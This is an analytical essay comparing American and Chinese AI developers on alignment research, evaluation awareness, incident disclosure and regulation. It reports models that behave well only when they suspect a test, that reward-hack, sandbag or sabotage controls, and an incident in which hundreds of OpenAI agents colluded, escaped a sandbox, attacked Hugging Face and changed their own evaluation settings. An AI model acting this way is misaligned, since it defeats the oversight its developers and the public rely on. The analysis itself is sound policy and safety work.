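According to The Next Web, the researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, so it does not show that DeepSeek's model is the most honest. V4 Pro sometimes wrote that its situation was probably fictional, but was not capable enough to act on this consistently. More capable models have tended to show more awareness of being tested, so DeepSeek's figure will probably rise as its models improve. Concordia AI's tests of the August version of V4 Pro already suggest a rise. The method may also miss a model that recognises a test without writing it down.

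A little arithmetic shows how awareness can distort a comparison. Let w be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share m of all the tests, its rate in the tests it does not recognise is

u = m / (1 − w)

Take a model that recognises 80 percent of tests, as Claude Opus 4.5 roughly did, and misbehaves in 4 percent of them. Its rate when it suspects nothing is 0.04/0.2, or 20 percent. A model that recognises 17 percent and misbehaves in 10 percent has a rate of 0.10/0.83, or about 12 percent. The first model looks much safer in the test and would be more dangerous in use. (The misbehaviour rates here are invented.)

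The same formula applies to Anthropic's sandbox. For awareness alone to explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise at least 92 percent of the scenarios as tests and behave well only for that reason. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a different test, a pre-release version of the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, though considering the possibility is weaker than being sure of it. Still, the figures don't show how much of the improvement would survive in real use, and Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its behaviour harder to predict.

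The formula describes the worst case, because many models that recognise a test may behave no differently. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the average score was 0.71 for awareness of circumstances such as monitoring, but only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotaging controls. A model that recognises a test can even look worse than it is, if it treats an obvious fiction as a game with nothing at stake.

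Clement Neo, who founded Neo Research, told reporters that Western companies such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this problem, while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability. Even if that is true, Claude still recognised more tests than any other model. The House committee's worry that ordinary evaluations miss important behaviour therefore applies at least as much to American models as to Chinese ones. National bias is not an obvious problem here, because Neo's laboratory is in neither country, it used an American test, and its worst result was for an American model.

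### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would test both countries' models with the same tasks, tools, computing budget, monitor and reasoning settings, and with extra filters either on or off for all companies. Huang and colleagues found that letting three Qwen models reason before answering raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18 to 33 percent. Testing one model with reasoning and another without it could therefore produce a difference unrelated to how careful either developer was.

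Ability is harder to hold constant. Comparing the newest models from each country shows what people face today, but the American model is stronger. To learn which country's methods would work better if its developers were in the lead, testers should compare models of equal ability, even if one is half a year older. They should also use situations in which a model could act harmfully without being told to, and estimate how often each model recognises that it is being tested.

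No published test does all of this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, found that evidence about the relevant abilities and tendencies is scattered and unevenly evaluated.

| Test | Both countries' models | Harmful act is the model's own idea | Takes account of ability | Takes account of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
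| CAISI, hijacking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Sometimes | Scores it separately | Scores it, but does not correct for it |
| Irregular, banned use of memory | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, weakened sandbox | No | Yes | No | Records suspicion, but does not correct for it |

Huang and colleagues came closest, and others could improve on their test without waiting for new models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is already among the 13 models. Testers could add GLM-5.2 and drop the situations in which the model is ordered to misbehave, then compare one Chinese and one American model of roughly equal ability on the same test. One pair would not show which country's developers are more careful, but testers could repeat the comparison each time a Chinese model caught up with an older American one.

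## Alignment research and safety practice inside the companies

A model's behavior in a test depends partly on research that its developer did or borrowed before training it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ alignment researchers. In China, most alignment research takes place in universities and state-backed laboratories, whose staff can't inspect a company's unreleased model or delay its training.

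### Who does the research

The latest edition of Concordia AI's survey *State of AI Safety in China* (July 2026) counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Of the 28 research groups Concordia considered most important, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten, although safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an older study of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes.

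AI safety research in China has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that output rose from 6 papers a month over a seven-month period to an average of nearly 15 a month over the following six months. It found only 11 key groups.

The 2024 edition defined safety research broadly. Alignment was the largest category, but the edition also counted work on resisting attacks, watermarking AI text and detecting deepfakes. It included little interpretability research, which studies a model's internals to work out what it is computing, partly because the survey left out studies of small models, where much of that work is done. One of the 11 groups belonged to Microsoft's research arm in Asia, so some of the safety research counted as Chinese came from an American company.

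The Future of Life Institute's index has the best count of the companies' own published research that might help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added the Chinese companies.

| Developer | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Public plan for monitoring AI used internally | Support for outside safety researchers |
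|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Promised once AI can automate its research | Fellowships, free use of models |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Extra monitoring if it judges the risk too high | Fund of $5 million to $15 million a year |
| OpenAI | 28 | Yes, for internal coding agents | $7.5 million to a British-run fund, free use of models |
| Meta | 9 | Regular risk assessments of internal use | Early access for some testers |
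| Alibaba | 4 | None | Open-weight models |
| Z.ai | 0 | None | Open-weight models |
| DeepSeek | 0 | None | Open-weight models, including versions saved partway through training |
| xAI | 0 | None | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published 20 of these papers in the first five months of 2026, an average of four a month, while Concordia AI found 57 Chinese papers in April alone. The institute's list leaves out every American university and non-profit, and nobody has counted both countries' papers by the same rules, so these figures can't be used to compare how much safety research the two countries do.

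Chinese companies have probably published more than the four papers from Alibaba, since the institute did not examine ByteDance, whose Responsible AI team was one of the 11 key groups in 2024. But the two counts suggest that companies still account for a small part of a large national research effort.

Chinese AI research in general follows a similar pattern. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) describes an index of AI papers showing that universities and public institutes are still the backbone of Chinese research, while American companies are involved in a wider range of research. A low count of safety papers from a Chinese company is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to safety than the same count from an American one. The pattern is a less convincing explanation when a company has published no safety papers at all.

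Staff figures are rougher. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a Chinese AI safety community and are seeking donations, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach employees of these companies. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. There is no comparable total for the American companies, but Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work in the autumn of 2026, at least ten times the estimate for a typical Chinese company's whole team.

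Independent researchers in China also have "basically no money", according to a ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino quoted in EconoTimes. Foreign non-profits can't easily fund them, because Chinese law requires such groups to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Corvino thinks these conditions favour people inside established institutions.

### Why it matters where researchers work

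A university group can study a finished open-weight model in detail, and it can publish unwelcome results without asking the company. It has much less influence over training, where misaligned goals might first arise.

CMLKevin and Sun give the example of flawed training environments. Developers train agents in artificial environments that set a task and reward success. If an environment has a flaw, the model can earn the reward by cheating, and training then teaches it to cheat. Chinese companies buy many of these environments from outside suppliers. When the Chinese company Xiaomi published the environments for one of its models, two-thirds turned out to leak information through the code's change history. CMLKevin and Sun report that project leaders would rather have senior researchers improve models' capabilities than look for such flaws, and that the companies widely believe they would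 lose too much by slowing development.

This is a concrete reason to expect less careful training in China, though it comes from private conversations and includes no comparison with American environments. American models also exploit flaws in their tests. There are some signs of change in China. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for discouraging agents from cheating, both of which came after the index's count ended.

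The American lead looks much smaller in credible plans for controlling superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, and it failed Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies.

The panel found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for keeping superintelligence under control. They scored higher because they had published more relevant research and supported outside researchers. Several reviewers thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, because finding a problem inside a model does not prevent it. The reviewers saw little sign that the Chinese companies had engaged with the subject. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy, but the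 panel could not grade it without seeing it.

### How far safety knowledge spreads

American companies publish much of their alignment research, so Chinese developers can read it for free. By early 2024, researchers in China were trying to improve Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced for training a model to follow written principles.

People can check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions, but if developers penalise the model for writing such intentions down, it may keep them and stop recording them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that developers should be cautious about this kind of training, and Z.ai, a Chinese company, endorsed the same principle. The principle can be hard to follow. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally applied such training to some released models. It says it fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage.

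OpenAI could find that mistake because it had people looking for it. A company can read a full description of a method and still lack the experience to notice when the method has gone wrong, the computing power to run the tests, or a manager who will delay a release because of the results.

Even American companies share less with each other than they could. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in the year. Contact between the United States and China is even more limited, but it exists. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Concordia AI visited OpenAI in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees.

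The earlier formula for the difference in takeover risk can include the part that doesn't travel. There, p is the chance that a developer keeps control of its AI if it does the extra safety work, and q the chance if it doesn't. Suppose a Chinese developer that does the work gets only a fraction t of the benefit, because some of the skill stays in America. Its chance of keeping control is then q + t(p − q). If a_H and a_R are the chances that the American and Chinese winners do the work, the difference in risk becomes

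r_R − r_H = (a_H − t·a_R)(p − q)

With the earlier values of p = 0.5, q = 0.1, a_H = 0.6 and a_R = 0.3, a Chinese victory adds 12 percentage points of takeover risk if the Chinese developer gets all the benefit of shared research, 18 if it gets half, and 24 if it gets none. Sharing everything would halve the extra risk, and the remaining 12 points come from the developer's lower willingness to do the work, which research papers can't change. A Chinese victory would also add 12 points if the developer were as willing as the American one but could use only half of what it read, so an outsider who saw only the result couldn't tell whether the developer lacked willingness or skill.

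AI may soon supply some of that skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

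If this works on larger models, a company with a safety team of ten could have agents work on known failures instead of spending years training specialists. Chinese developers would probably have similarly capable agents within a year, given the usual gap between the countries' models. Differences in skill would then matter less relative to differences in willingness to devote computing power and time to the work.

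The agents succeeded in addressing failures that people could already measure. If a model hides its aims whenever it suspects a test, there may be no reliable score for an agent to improve. Small models are also poor substitutes for a system that understands its situation better than its testers do.

Someone also has to decide which research is worth doing, and AI models have been bad at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking them to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models did about as well as guessing and a third did worse. For now, a company without experienced researchers could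 automate fixing known faults and still overlook more serious ones.

### Copying and theft

A developer can also take a competitor's abilities without reading its research. In distillation, the copier sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. In the simplest version, training adjusts the new model to minimise

L = −Σ log P(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is the stronger model's answer, and P(y | x) is the probability that the new model gives that answer. The sum includes only the questions the copier asked. A copier that wants a model that programs well will ask mostly about programming, so this training does little to determine what the new model would do if it could switch off its own monitoring.

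The original developer may have spent months looking for bad behaviour in such situations and correcting it. The copier sees none of the failed training runs, the test results or the reasons for the corrections. It may even throw out the stronger model's refusals, because they are useless for its purpose.

A model trained to copy a stronger one probably picks up some of its good behaviour along with its abilities. If the stronger model answers honestly and stays within its instructions, the copy will learn from those examples, and a careful developer could choose questions that elicit more of them. But a model that imitates good behaviour in ordinary conversations may act differently when the stakes are higher.

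Stealing a model's parameters transfers much more, because the thief gets everything that training put into the model, including its alignment. If an American company had built a reliably aligned system, a Chinese developer that stole it and ran it unchanged could be safer than one that built its own. But the thief would have strong reasons to change the system, since it would have learned to follow an American company's intentions. Retraining could damage the alignment, and the people doing it would lack the original developer's monitoring software and knowledge of the model's weaknesses. The thief might also have stolen the model before its developer had finished testing it.

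Copying also leaves a company less time to learn from the failures of weaker models. If the original developer took a year to reach some level of ability and the copier takes two months, the copier has ten fewer months of that experience. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's fear that China would steal an American system and take less care with it, even if Chinese developers are no less conscientious by nature. It also means that security against theft can reduce takeover risk as well as protect profits, including when the copier is another American company.

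### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of control happened at OpenAI, one of the companies with the most alignment research. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as the host recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help investigate the breach.

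OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with many copies running as separate agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, OpenAI said that five agents also got into its own research computers on 19 July and changed settings for their evaluation.

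This was misalignment, though not an attempt to seize power. The agents worked together towards a goal that OpenAI had not given them, using means it had not allowed. A developer that tests each agent alone could miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds of them can cooperate.

Before the break-in, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It had also publicly described its monitoring system, in which another AI model reviews everything that internal coding agents write and do, including their private reasoning. Of the nine companies in the index, OpenAI had the clearest public plan for monitoring its own agents.

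The incident therefore gives more reason to doubt that safety work succeeds than to doubt that American companies do it. In the formula, this is a reason to lower p, the chance that a developer keeps control if it does the extra work. A lower p shrinks the difference between a careful winner and a careless one, which weakens the safety argument for an American victory.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and paused some training for two weeks. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), an outside review of the monitoring in place that July, found significant gaps. In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation of its strongest models and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI also gave outsiders enough access to find faults, which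 is a better sign than its own assurances. But it took these measures after the agents had attacked another company, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Incidents that stay private

Nothing on this scale has come to light at a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's panel mentions one incident at Alibaba, in which an AI agent acted without permission, and credits the company with handling it properly.

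The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, how many the company notices and how many of those become public. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents. The first notices eight, of which four become public. The second notices four, of which one becomes public. The second company appears four times as safe because it notices fewer incidents and keeps a larger share of them secret.

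Chinese companies seem more like the second. Small safety teams will probably notice less, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published no plan for monitoring the models they use internally. Z.ai did tell the institute that it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for unexpected actions by AI and watches for suspicious outputs as they occur. China Economic Review reported that most Chinese releases come without any safety disclosure, which also suggests that the companies don't usually volunteer bad news.

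Chinese companies may also have had fewer incidents. Their models are weaker, and with less computing power they are less likely to run a thousand agents at once. The available evidence doesn't show whether they had fewer incidents or kept them secret, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that their systems are safe or that they are hiding an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

American openness had limits here too. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and announced its own findings, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet. The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers had no outside victim, so OpenAI's account of it is better evidence that the company will report failures it could have hidden.

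### What employees can say

Staff may reveal problems that a company prefers to hide. Of the companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs. The three Chinese companies had not published one, and the institute notes that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers.

The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their policies, and criticised Meta in particular for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it. Still, some of what American employees think reaches the press. Thorbecke's column appeared with a note that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

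Chinese employees sometimes speak openly as well. In September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a personal blog post that spread widely (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu expected AI to match his specialist programming within a year. He wrote that slacking off or obstructing the work would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would end his career anyway, and so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

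Liu fears AI escaping control less than he fears losing his work and seeing a few companies control the best AI. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to have the most advanced systems. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Leaders in both countries are also pursuing AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Anthropic and OpenAI have the same ambition and far more people studying what could go wrong. That is an advantage if those people can delay the work when they find a problem. OpenAI's two-week halt is weak evidence that they can, because it came only after an attack on another company.

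## Whether each government could and would stop a dangerous project

If the people inside a company can't delay dangerous work, their government may still be able to. China's government has much broader power over companies than any American agency, but its binding AI rules mostly concern what models show the public. It was the U.S. government that suddenly forced a leading model offline in 2026.

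### What China checks before release

China's main binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as any general chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials also test the model before they approve it.

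Under a national standard, the tests should cover 31 risks in five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it when deciding whether to approve a service, so few companies can ignore it.

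Loss of control is not among the 31 risks, and the tests examine a model's answers rather than its actions during long tasks.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. If a Chinese company's agents had done the same, these rules would not yet have applied to the company.

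The exemption doesn't limit the Chinese state's power to intervene. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, destroying most of the industry. Party leaders could probably stop a training run within a day if they knew about it.

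### Chinese guidance and plans

Chinese officials have begun to address loss of control, but so far mainly in nonbinding documents. Thorbecke reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly adds loss-of-control risks. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. A binding article in the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, calls only for better monitoring and supervision of AI risks and sets no test or threshold.

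TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, could make the framework more specific. Its new working group on AI safety has vice-chairs from the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police ministry research institute, according to AI Safety in China, so some of the people writing the standards work closely with those who enforce the law. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, its chair called for anticipating frontier risks. But the six priorities TC260 published days later did not mention loss of control. The closest were agent safety and guardrail design.

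State testers have made a similar start. In February, CAICT, the institute that publishes anonymised safety results, added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks, and the first results covered agents that run on users' own devices. The industry ministry's newer benchmark looks more like the old chatbot tests. Chen lists its six areas, starting with content safety, and reports 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard.

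Officials could ask for more relevant tests if they wanted them. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of losing control were already present and measurable.

A new law could turn some of this guidance into legal duties. In November 2026 Chinese officials announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, which should include development as well as release. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law that would require developers to monitor for and prevent catastrophes from loss of control, but nobody outside the government knows how much of this a final law would contain. *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival may make officials more willing to act, but it places no legal duty on developers.

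Chinese agencies responded quickly to OpenClaw, an agent program that spread rapidly in early 2026, but they advised users rather than ordering anyone to withdraw it. Between February and March, a vulnerability database, the cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security all published warnings, with the ministry calling its guidance the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The standards committee TC260 also drafted a guide to installing and using the program safely. Advice was a reasonable response to a program whose main dangers were leaked data and malicious add-ons, but it is little evidence of how the agencies would treat an AI that resisted shutdown.

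### What American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. This makes many of their voluntary promises legally binding. The law covers catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. Fortune describes these risks as incidents causing more than 50 deaths.

Unlike China's Interim Measures, SB 53 also covers models that only a developer's own staff use. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office an assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

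California's SB 53 gives no official the power to forbid a training run. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check them. It is mainly meant to gather evidence for later laws. Ziosi argues that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

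SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It also included annual outside audits and penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

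California's SB 53, the weaker law, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents attacked the company for two and a half days. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. But SB 53 generally counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the break-in met the reporting threshold.

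OpenAI has since asked California to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Weeks later, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of a breach in February made a second accusation. The watchdog says OpenAI broke the law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

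New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

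The federal government could oppose all three laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears slowing development.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The federal government's own AI testing is mostly voluntary. In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. The order states that the section on this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

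CAISI also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI focuses on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A company could cooperate fully with both programmes without the government learning whether its model had unwanted goals.

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

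The American government can therefore take a closed model away from hundreds of millions of people almost overnight, without a new law or a trial. The case is weaker evidence of what it would do about misaligned AI, because the danger, however serious, came from people misusing the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details, but the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic described the technique as a narrow way of getting the model to find software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak, though it had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

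The order also left Anthropic's American employees free to keep training and running the models. If Mythos 5 had been trying to escape its developers, cutting off the customers would have removed some of its opportunities but left it running inside the company.

The suspension lasted 18 days. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments. The possibility of new restrictions may influence Anthropic's later models more than the suspension did.

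The government can sometimes restrict a release without a formal order. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the resulting system as ad hoc and says it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials. Improvised powers like these let officials respond to dangers that lawmakers didn't anticipate. But a company can't predict what will trigger them, and a later administration might not use them. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear procedures and technical grounds.

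### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has tried a slower method, a lawsuit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By then, other states had also put pressure on OpenAI through a coalition of 15 that wanted more information about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

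Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The case therefore concerns internal testing, which China's Interim Measures do not cover.

According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. California says it still lacks a full account. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", publicly available information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that every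 major laboratory had encountered the same problem.

The fines would matter little to OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The court orders California wants are more important, because a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests unreleased models. But California sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI can contest the suit for much longer, so a lawsuit is too slow to stop a test that is going wrong, though it can make later tests safer.

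The suit also shows that officials who don't answer to the president can take action against an American company. A Chinese prosecutor could hardly sue a national champion if the party's leaders wanted its project to continue.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Covers loss of control? | Reaches models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | Mainly covers content | No |
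| China: national standard for generative AI | Formally voluntary, but regulators use it | No | No |
| China: Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Yes | Guidance only |
| China: legislation announced in November 2026 | Not yet law | Unknown | Planned to cover the full life cycle |
| China: *Qiushi* essay | No | Yes | No |
| California: SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through risk reports |
| New York: RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Largely as in California |
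| US: executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Covers hacking ability | Only if a company offers access |
| US: export-control orders | Yes | Can restrict access, whatever the danger | Only for foreign nationals |

### Who could warn the government

An employee may know about a dangerous model months before any inspector does. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out many of the engineers most likely to notice strange behaviour during training. The state's general employment law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but building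 a model that might escape is not necessarily illegal.

China has no comparable protection for AI employees. The Interim Measures let users report unlawful services to the authorities, but this does little to help an engineer who is worried about a model that has no users yet. The engineer would have to warn an official privately.

The experience of Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, might discourage people in China from reporting a dangerous AI project. At the end of 2019 he privately warned colleagues about a new illness. National leaders had good reason to want his warning, but the local police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after he had died of COVID and central government investigators had called on them to do so.

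The United States has an advantage here, though a smaller one than the existence of a whistleblower law suggests. State prosecutors add to it because they can act on a warning that the company or the federal government ignores.

### Chips and court rulings

People who think China might slow down for safety often point to two choices that may have held back its AI industry. China has refused Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington lifted its ban on selling them. The Chinese government has also publicised court rulings that stop companies from dismissing workers simply because AI can do their jobs.

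China has reasons other than caution for not buying Nvidia's H200 chips, although a government that wanted to win the race at any cost would probably have bought them. China wants its own chipmakers to grow, and they need customers. Buying from Nvidia would leave Chinese companies dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, and the H200 is at least one generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Chinese leaders are also trying to expand domestic chip production. If they were limiting computing power out of caution, they would restrict large training runs on Chinese chips too.

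The refusal therefore shows that Beijing will accept slower AI progress to gain independence from America, but not that it would do so for safety. Washington's decision to allow the sales is also hard to reconcile with a policy of winning at any cost.

The court rulings make AI less profitable for employers, since a company saves little by automating a job if it must keep paying the worker. This could reduce investment in an industry that already attracts much less private money than its American rival ($12.4 billion compared with $285.9 billion in 2025). But fear of unemployment and unrest is enough to explain the rulings. They also affect companies that use AI and don't stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. Meanwhile, the state is pushing businesses to adopt AI agents as quickly as possible.

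Still, the rulings are evidence that the Chinese government will put social stability ahead of AI companies' profits. This supports the argument from party control if leaders see misaligned AI as a threat to stability before they depend on the technology.

### Talks between the two governments

In September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump also opposed a slowdown. These refusals are poor evidence of what either government would do in an emergency. Each had a reason to refuse publicly even if it took the danger seriously, because agreeing first might have weakened its negotiating position. Shutting down one project that is visibly out of control would also be far less disruptive than slowing a whole industry. The refusals do suggest that general worry about where AI is heading won't lead either government to act early.

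The United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI that month, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials might have suspected American intelligence, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. But American officials could have explained only what they knew. California had to investigate to learn that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and Chinese officials may know even less about incidents inside their own laboratories.

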